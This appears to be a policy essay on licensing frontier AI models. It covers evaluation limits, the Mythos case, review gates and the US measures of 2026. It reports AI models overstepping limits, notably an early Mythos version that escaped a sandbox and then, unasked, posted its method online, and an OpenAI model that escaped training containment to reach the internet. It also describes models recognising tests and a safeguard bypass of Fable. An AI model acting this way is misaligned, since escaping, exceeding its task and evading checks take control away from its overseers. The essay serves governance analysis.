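Developers of large models test snapshots, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Mythos, describes early signs during training that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold its first 24-hour review before wide internal use. A regulator with access to the same snapshots could presumably have seen the same signs, but they pointed to general strength rather than to hacking in particular.

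### What tests of a finished model miss

Once a model exists, reviewers can ask it to do something dangerous. Failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the reviewers may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, and it can matter as much as a new model. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with simple software around it, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%.

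The amount of computation allowed during a test has a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study led by AISI staff, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave up to 12 models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they allowed five million tokens per question instead of the usual 64,000 or so. Models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they learned whether each answer was correct. Scores rose substantially on several tests, including the hacking tests, and newer models generally gained most from the largest budgets. A reviewer who keeps the same limit every year will therefore increasingly underestimate new models.

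Users can discover these gains after release by building better tools or spending more, even if Northfield never changes N-5. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score at many levels of computation instead of one. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the reviewer at least knows that it understates the model's capability. A licensing authority could then require a safety margin, though it would have to guess how large the margin should be.

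A few attempts are also a poor guide to what many users will achieve. If a model succeeds at an attack once in ten attempts on average, a reviewer who tries it ten times will see only failures 35% of the time, while a criminal group can try thousands of times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimated the probability p that a model would produce a particular harmful answer, such as a key ingredient of a chemical weapon, even if it usually refused. They converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and found that the highest ψ in a set of n queries rises roughly linearly with log n. Testers can therefore extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten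 of the true risk.

A tenfold error is large, but far better than assuming that a behaviour absent from the test will never occur. The method forecasts how the same model will behave when it is used more, not what the next model will be able to do. It also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, whereas an attacker changes tactics after each refusal.

Tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Anthropic ran automated checks on Mythos's behaviour throughout training, but these poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers. Early versions used inside the company then took reckless actions that the checks had not led it to expect. In one case, a tester asked the model to break out of a restricted computer and send a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic recorded a few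 dozen significant incidents and admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it started using them. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour during a test less reassuring.

Finally, a test becomes saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, and it can then no longer measure how much better the next model is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Mythos succeeded on every attempt at all six of the institute's hacking tasks that take experts eight hours or more, even under a tight limit on computation. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

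A saturated test can still show that a model needs restrictions. If an authority has decided to restrict any model that can carry out a certain attack, it only has to see the attack succeed. But once every new model passes the test, the authority has to restrict all of them or find a harder test.

### Mythos as a test case

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected partners, mainly because of the model's hacking skills. The clearest gain was in writing exploits, programs that use a known flaw to take control of other software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues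 attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Other tests show a much smaller change. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws from a description, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Almost every successful Firefox exploit relied on the same two flaws, which shows how a score can jump once a model learns to use one or two particular openings. Mythos still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company's testers worried most that Mythos could also combine partial exploits into complete attacks. This is the all-or-nothing problem again, since an attacker gains little from partial exploits until a model can combine them.

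Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos had a smaller lead on Anthropic's broader index of general ability, where the company later placed it 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was close to the same trend line.

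The size of the jump is open to dispute. *How good is Mythos?* argues that some of the evidence fits a model exactly on trend just as well as one several months ahead. Epoch AI itself found less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws than in exploiting them. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations were also spending far more on searching for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos found one minor flaw. Part of the confusion came from saturated tests, on which GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Mythos.

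Forecasters predicted general software skill much more accurately than hacking. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score of 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March, and Mythos scored 93.9% in April. On Cybench, Mythos solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, about eight months before Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90%. They had warned that their method might be too cautious because it ignored gains from extra computation during use.

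AISI also had to revise its own estimates quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't treat these trends as predictions, but a regulator who did would have had to double its one-year forecast within three months, and the new forecast would still have been too low.

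Even Anthropic had little warning from earlier results that Mythos would be good at exploiting software flaws. A month before Anthropic announced Mythos, its researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, with a success rate near zero when it worked alone. No one can predict from a series of near-zero results when a high one will come. Anthropic attributes the faster general progress to particular advances by its human researchers and keeps the details secret. An outsider who knew only how much computation Mythos would use would therefore have missed the main cause, and an official who knew about the advances would have had to guess how much they would help.

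Testing before release, by contrast, worked. Anthropic itself found Mythos's exploit skill. Outside testers received an early copy, and one saw it complete a simulated company attack that no model had finished before. These tests still understated the model's abilities. A later version completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and also finished a second simulation, set in an industrial control system, that the earlier version had failed to complete. An authority would need to make sure it tests the version Northfield intends to sell, and run a final check if training continues during the review.

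The simulations also had no active defenders, so AISI could not conclude that Mythos would succeed against well-protected networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes the same limit for GPT-5.5. A reviewer who refused a model because of such results would have a strong warning, but not proof, that it could harm a well-defended target.

Two details weaken the support this case gives to a release licence. Anthropic had been using early versions of Mythos internally since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so an official review just before release would have found a hacking skill to which the company's staff and computers had already been exposed. Anthropic also restricted Mythos for reasons other than the requirements of its own safety policy, which it judged the model to satisfy. A regulator that copied that policy into a licence might therefore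 have detected the skill but had no rule that allowed it to refuse release.

### Which jumps a reviewer could catch

How well detection works depends on the type of jump and how early someone has to find it. The table gives a rough judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Sort of jump | Before training | During training | In the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability rises well above the trend | Unlikely if the cause is a new method | Likely, with access to snapshots | Yes |
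| A known danger appears where earlier models scored near zero | Sometimes, with fine-tuning or finer scores | Likely, if testers run the right test | Yes, with enough computation and attempts |
| An ability depends on better tools or much more computation | No | Unlikely | Partly, if scores are still rising at the largest budget |
| A dangerous answer is very rare | No | Unlikely | Partly, by forecasting from repeated samples |
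| A danger for which nobody has a test | No | No | Only by luck, or through use |

Mythos belongs in the top two rows, and hacking is unusually easy to test. A computer can check whether an exploit works, and reviewers can repeat the test thousands of times on disposable machines. Because reviewers can't check a model's advice by making a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos instead included expert judgements of what it could contribute and trials of how much it helped people with virology protocols. Such trials are slower, involve fewer attempts and measure the danger less directly, so reviewers would probably miss more.

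In the invented cost-benefit example, with a 30% chance of a visible jump, the licence was worthwhile only if reviewers caught at least about 27% of the dangerous models that reached them after a jump. Mythos suggests that good reviewers can exceed that rate for known dangers that a computer can score, though it is only one case. For a danger that nobody has thought of, the rate could be close to zero.

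A training licence is less useful because the regulator must rely on forecasts made before training, which are least reliable when a developer has found something new and the next model departs from the trend. A regulator that refused a licence only when a forecast predicted danger would have had little reason to stop the training of Mythos.

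## When permission is required and how long review takes

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks when the company announced it. Officials would have reviewed the model at the end of those six weeks under a licence for release, and at the beginning under a licence for internal use. A law could also require permission before training starts, when there is no model yet. Reviewers can know more about a model if the review happens later, but a refusal can then prevent fewer harms.

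| Gate | What a reviewer can know about N-5 | Harms a refusal can still prevent | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Northfield's plans, its security and the record of N-4, but no test results | All of them, including theft and escape during training | Idle chips, refusals based on forecasts, a burden on new companies |
| Before internal deployment | Test results for the finished model | Misuse by staff, sabotage of research, hidden acceleration of research, and everything that follows release | Slower research, exposure of trade secrets, disputes over when use begins |
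| Before release | Test results and the record of internal use | Misuse by outsiders and the spread of copies | Customers wait, and Northfield may decide to keep N-5 to itself |

Forecasts of a model's abilities are poor, so a licence to train makes most sense as a check on the training site. An inspector can find out who has access to the weights, whether the training computers can reach the internet, and how quickly someone can halt the run, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

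The same wait sets the developer back by different amounts at each gate. Suppose N-5 would let Northfield's researchers work 25% faster than N-4 does. A 30-day review before internal deployment sets their research back by six days, since they carry on with N-4 in the meantime. A 30-day wait before training delays N-5 by the full 30 days, unless Northfield applies while it is still preparing the run. With a 30-day wait before release, Northfield loses 30 days of sales but no research time.

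### Why license development too

Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring a licence only for release might be inadequate for models that could cause large-scale harm. A model can leak or be stolen before the developer releases it. Developers also try models on paid testers and their own staff first, so development and deployment overlap in practice. A company may never intend to release a model, since it could use the model to invent things and sell those instead. Oversight of development would also show the regulator sooner how the technology was changing.

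Their development licence would require protection against theft, registers of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They worried about the cost to new companies and suggested subsidies for smaller ones.

They cite two American precedents for control at this stage. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it and must fly under special restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. The second precedent is closer to internal deployment because the danger comes from having the material. However, officials know which pathogens are on the list and why, whereas when N-5's training begins, nobody knows what it will be able to do.

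### The custody clause in S. 2938

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill in the U.S. Congress, restricts the deployment of AI systems, which it defines as releasing them, selling them or otherwise providing access to them "outside the custody of the developer". If Northfield used N-5 only internally, to write code, run experiments and design N-6, the restriction would not apply, however much N-5 sped up Northfield's research.

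The bill's fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in the testing programme, whether or not it releases anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the bill has no means of enforcement against a system that stays inside the company. But the fine can only force Northfield to hand over N-5 for testing, not to stop using it. Officials would also have to know that N-5 existed before they could ask for it, and as Kwon and Casper point out, an internal model has no customers, reviewers or competitors to draw attention to it. Northfield might even argue that the bill doesn't apply, since it covers systems intended "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

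The California and New York laws cover more of a company's internal use of its models. Large developers must explain in their safety plans how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and send officials a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. Kwon and Casper find two weaknesses. Both laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Officials also can't check the summaries, because they don't receive the test results behind them. In Europe, the AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which probably includes internal deployment, but it requires detailed reports on a model only when the model reaches the market.

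Even in a law written for internal deployment, it would be hard to define when deployment starts. A release happens on a particular day, but an internal model can move from experiment to everyday tool over several months as its developer retrains it on company code and gives it more permissions, without any single change looking important. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report test scores for internal models at each major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Developers would also report how long the models work without human direction and what share of the changes to the training software a human expert reviews. A law could base a permission requirement on either of these measures, for example by requiring permission before N-5 may alter the training software without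 human review.

### How long models stay inside

In April 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that companies would increasingly have reasons to keep their best models to themselves. The most valuable use of such a model may be to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Withholding the model also keeps competitors from learning from it. Inside the company, the model may have weaker safeguards than a public version and more access to code, chips and data.

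They admitted that the public evidence was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The company finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 Anthropic already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

The examples from 2026 are similar. Mythos spent six weeks inside Anthropic, which said the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", according to a statement quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Staff reported that it made them four times as productive on average. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model built for long tasks had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and two months later only a limited number of staff could use the model. These lags range from six weeks to more than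 a year and show no clear trend. The sample is also biased, because outsiders can't measure the lag for a model its developer has never mentioned.

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. Others saw pressure to release them, because companies need revenue and like to boast. One participant described a middle course, in which a company keeps a large model internal and sells cheaper models trained on its outputs. A release licence would then cover the cheaper models but not the original.

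### OpenAI's pause and its new stages

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its restrictions during training, before even internal deployment. OpenAI was training it to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and contacted a chatbot on the live internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so training went on until someone halted it by hand two and a half hours later.

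OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume them after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system with further attacks. It abandoned the run and planned a new one. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate.

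Only a licence for training would have applied to this model, and it might not have helped. An official who read the safety case could easily have accepted the same assumption that OpenAI had. Finding the gap required someone to attack the system. When OpenAI later had its strongest models do this, they found several more weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups these into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. A training licence is therefore much more useful if it depends on attempts to break the containment than if it depends on documents.

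Requiring permission before internal deployment also creates some danger of its own unless the law requires containment during the tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models under test in the Hugging Face breach in July had reduced safeguards so that testers could see the models' full cybersecurity capabilities. A licensing authority would want the same sort of test before it let Northfield's staff use N-5.

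OpenAI has since divided its controls into three stages, and a model must pass a review before it moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes them:

1. During research, the model runs in closed environments with no live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.
2. During internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and monitors its actions closely.
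3. After release, the safeguards also have to cope with misuse by a very large number of people.

These stages correspond closely to the three gates, but OpenAI decides when a model may pass. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached "Critical" capability, whatever the plans for release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach that level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

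Outsiders have started to work at these earlier stages too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. There is some evidence that such work finds problems. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

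OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. The company concedes that these documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. It has also proposed a series of capability thresholds and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If a public authority judged the safeguards, this would be a licence for development. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show.

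OpenAI says that a company that holds back alone may lose ground to its competitors. It made this argument soon after its two-week pause in August, which it describes as costly. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold that month. A licence that bound every domestic developer would remove the disadvantage of holding back relative to domestic competitors, but not foreign ones.

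### The arithmetic of delay

While officials review a finished model, its developer goes on building the next. If capability doubles every D days and a review takes R days, then during the review the frontier grows by a factor of

2^(R ÷ D)

| Doubling time | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review | 300-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 days | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 4.3 |
| 120 days | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 5.7 |
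| 14 days | 2 | 4.4 | 86 | – |

The first row uses a measured figure, AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, so the second row may be more accurate for hacking. The third row is for an extremely fast takeoff. In the earlier example of AI that improves AI software, with r = 2, the eighth or ninth doubling takes about two weeks. The last cell is empty because 300 days would contain 21 doublings at that rate, and the shortage of chips or some physical limit would almost certainly slow progress before then.

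The factor applies to whatever was doubling. Suppose that is the length of task a model can complete, with a doubling time of 120 days. If the best model can complete 12-hour tasks when the review starts, the best model will manage about 14 hours after 30 days, 20 hours after 90 days and 68 hours after 300 days. The newest model after 300 days isn't necessarily 5.7 times as dangerous, because harm may rise much more slowly than task length, or suddenly when a model can first complete a whole attack. The existence of N-6 also doesn't invalidate the review of N-5, as long as Northfield doesn't change N-5.

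The formula also assumes that development continues at full speed during the review. That is reasonable for a release gate. At an internal gate, Northfield can't use N-5 during the review, so its progress is somewhat slower. At a training gate, the next model doesn't exist yet, and most of the growth happens at companies that already have permission.

Only delay beyond what the developer would have chosen anyway counts against the licence. Anthropic held Mythos internally for 42 days, though no law required it. With a doubling time of 120 days, that is growth by a factor of 1.27, compared with 1.19 for a 30-day review. If officials had tested Mythos alongside Anthropic's staff, a 30-day review need not have delayed the announcement. The length of the review matters far more if N-5 is ready for sale when the review begins.

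A longer review can be worthwhile if it catches more dangerous models. In the visible-jump case of the earlier cost-benefit example, the licence cost 0.5 and reviewers caught half of the dangerous models that reached them. If a review three times as long cost 1.5, reviewers would have to catch about 81% of those models to justify the extra time. On the gradual path, even perfect detection would not justify the longer review, because people could repair most of the harm anyway.

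### Does slow review create jumps?

A common objection to slow review is that it makes progress more sudden for everyone outside the company. The public has only older models while much stronger ones accumulate inside the company, and then the authority approves one for release.

The gap between internal and public models doesn't by itself produce a jump in public capability, though the objection is right about the gap. Suppose Northfield finishes a model every 30 days and its models double in capability every 120 days, so each is 1.19 times as capable as the last. Without review, the public gets each model as it is finished. If every model instead spends 90 days in review and the authority can examine several at once, the public gets the same models 90 days later, still 30 days apart and each still 1.19 times as capable as the one before.

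If the authority can examine only one model at a time, however, Northfield can submit only every third model, and the public sees steps of 1.68. With 300-day reviews, it sees every tenth model and steps of 5.7. At a doubling time of 14 days, 90-day reviews would turn steps of 4.4 into steps of 86. The larger steps come from skipped models, and Northfield might also skip models by choice if each application were expensive, or if it expected a refusal and chose to wait for a better model. Irregular review times have a milder effect. If the review of N-5 takes 90 days and that of N-6 takes 70, the two come out ten days apart, although Northfield finished them 30 days apart.

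The number of reviewers can matter as much as the length of a review. If Northfield finishes a model every 30 days, an authority that takes 90 days but never has a queue disturbs the public series less than one that takes 45 days but can handle only one application at a time.

The gap has drawbacks even when it creates no jump. Banks and software companies get used to the public models, while thieves who break into Northfield, or employees who misuse N-5, have something stronger. The gap also widens as progress speeds up. A 90-day review means a 1.68-fold gap when capability doubles every 120 days and a 2.8-fold gap when it doubles every 60. Slow release reviews also give Northfield another reason to use N-5 only internally, where no review applies.

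An internal gate avoids much of this. If the 90-day review comes before internal deployment and Northfield needs no second permission for release, its staff and customers can start using N-5 on the same day. But this would slow research at Northfield, and officials would have to judge N-5 without any record of its use. Such a record can matter, because the failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only when staff used it. When OpenAI later replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones.

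### Models beyond the licence's reach

A domestic licence can cover a foreign company that sells to domestic customers. S. 2938 forbids any person to deploy an untested system for use in American interstate or foreign commerce, and it counts publication of the weights as deployment. The authority could put pressure on a foreign seller through payment firms and cloud providers, but it can do little about a file on a foreign website. Anyone who downloads open weights (weights that the developer has published) can run the model on private computers without any check by the authority, and a ban is least likely to deter the people the authority most wants to stop.

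Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. In hacking the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These figures measure the lag of open models, so a foreign company that keeps its best model private may be closer to the frontier than they suggest. However, the forecast that Gan cites is in the same range, putting the leading country four to eight months ahead. Open models may also be further behind on unfamiliar work than on well-known tests, because developers can train for those tests.

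The lag limits how much harm a refusal can prevent. If the authority refuses N-5 because of its hacking skill, an open model with similar skill should appear in a little over six months. If the harm from N-5 would have been spread evenly over two years, the refusal prevents about 27% of it. In the earlier example of a visible jump, this reduces the benefit of the licence from 1.6 to 0.43, slightly less than its cost of 0.5. But if defenders used the six months well enough to avoid a quarter of the later harm, the benefit would be about 0.73, which is more than the cost.

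Defenders have to work quickly for that to happen. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Using N-5 to find and fix flaws during a delay would help only if the fixes reached people's computers before attackers could study them.

A long review, like a refusal, can protect the public only until an open model matches the one being withheld. If open models are four months behind, a 90-day review leaves N-5 about 30 days on the market before an open model matches it. A 300-day review would end six months after anyone could download an equivalent model.

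The lag can vary, though. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done, copy it and catch up. If copiers learn mainly by studying a released model or training on its answers, holding N-5 back also slows them down, and the refusal stays effective for longer than the average lag suggests. Holding it back doesn't help if the method leaks through published research or departing employees.

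The significance of a lag of several months also depends on how fast capability grows. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* makes this point about what insiders at AI companies know, since two months of extra information could be worth far more during very rapid progress than it is today. Similarly, if capability doubles every 120 days, an open model four months behind is half as capable as the frontier. If it doubles every 14 days, the frontier model is about 380 times as capable as the open models that the licence doesn't reach. Refusing a licence would then keep a much larger advance out of circulation for those four months. But with progress that fast, the greatest danger would probably be inside Northfield, where a licence for release doesn't apply.

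## Pre-release review in practice: the United States in 2026 and China

American officials examined and delayed several frontier models in 2026, although Congress had passed no law requiring companies to submit them. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass an official assessment before opening a chatbot to the public. Neither government calls its system a licence.

### From Mythos to the June order

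When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, federal testing of AI models was voluntary and attracted little attention. Within about two weeks the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, was testing the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). It did so even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards.

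On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement refers to voluntary improvements and mentions no test result that would stop a release. Even so, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

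The White House planned to go further with an executive order, but it postponed the signing on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's time to review a model from the draft's 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. Because an intelligence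 agency decides which models are covered, the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) predicted that the process would be classified, without public rule-making.

The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to those trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners on 7 April. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have had the model from 8 March, about two weeks after the company's staff began using it.

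Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This stops agencies from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't forbid them to use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so if officials asked a developer to delay a release, the developer could not sue on the basis of section 3(c).

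### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

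The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

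On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published commitments include early government access to models that advance the frontier, computing power for official tests, and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

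Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look trivial, and the government has published no technical account of its own. Officials had some reason to worry, because Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, and a bypass that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique fell far short of that.

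### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

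OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Accounts differ on whether officials could veto customers, which would be a much stronger power than a right to see who they were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

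CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official disputed the term: "No such permission is required or granted." The official also pointed to the June order, which Axios describes as barring mandatory licensing, though section 3(c) only states that the order does not authorise it.

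### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline, presented it to invited companies on 4 August, and chose not to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it apparently doesn't define either condition clearly. Officials from several agencies review each model for up to 30 days.

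Officials asked companies to submit models as close to their launch version as possible. This should make the results more accurate, since the later version of Mythos did better in tests than the early one. But it also means the developer's staff may have been using a model for weeks before officials see it. The reported rules limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff, in which case the review would briefly restrict internal deployment too, but it would not prevent harm from internal use before the review began.

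The framework does not cover models with published weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, whose makers have no reason to seek Washington's favour. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The secrecy may also reduce participation in the United States. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

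In September the White House sought to have American officials review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). That would delay testing by the institute, one of the few outside testers with a public record of measuring jumps in hacking ability. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In early December the arrangement still had no statute of its own.

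### A licence or a voluntary arrangement

The American measures of 2026 meet the definition of a licence to very different degrees.

| Measure | Could the company lawfully go ahead without permission? | What happened while officials were undecided | Nearest type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Yes | Release could go ahead | Voluntary testing |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Yes | Release could go ahead | Voluntary testing |
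| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Not for foreign nationals | Both models went offline | A licence, imposed after release |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June and July | Yes | OpenAI held back the public launch | Voluntary in law, close to a licence in effect |
| Framework of August | Yes, according to reports | Not publicly known | Voluntary testing, with export controls in reserve |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, considers the measures together. It argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer, that OpenAI understood the threat, and that the administration now decides what standards models must meet and when the public gets them. The libertarian Cato Institute reached much the same view. It called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and worse than a formal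 one, because companies have no public standard to meet and no clear way to dispute a decision.

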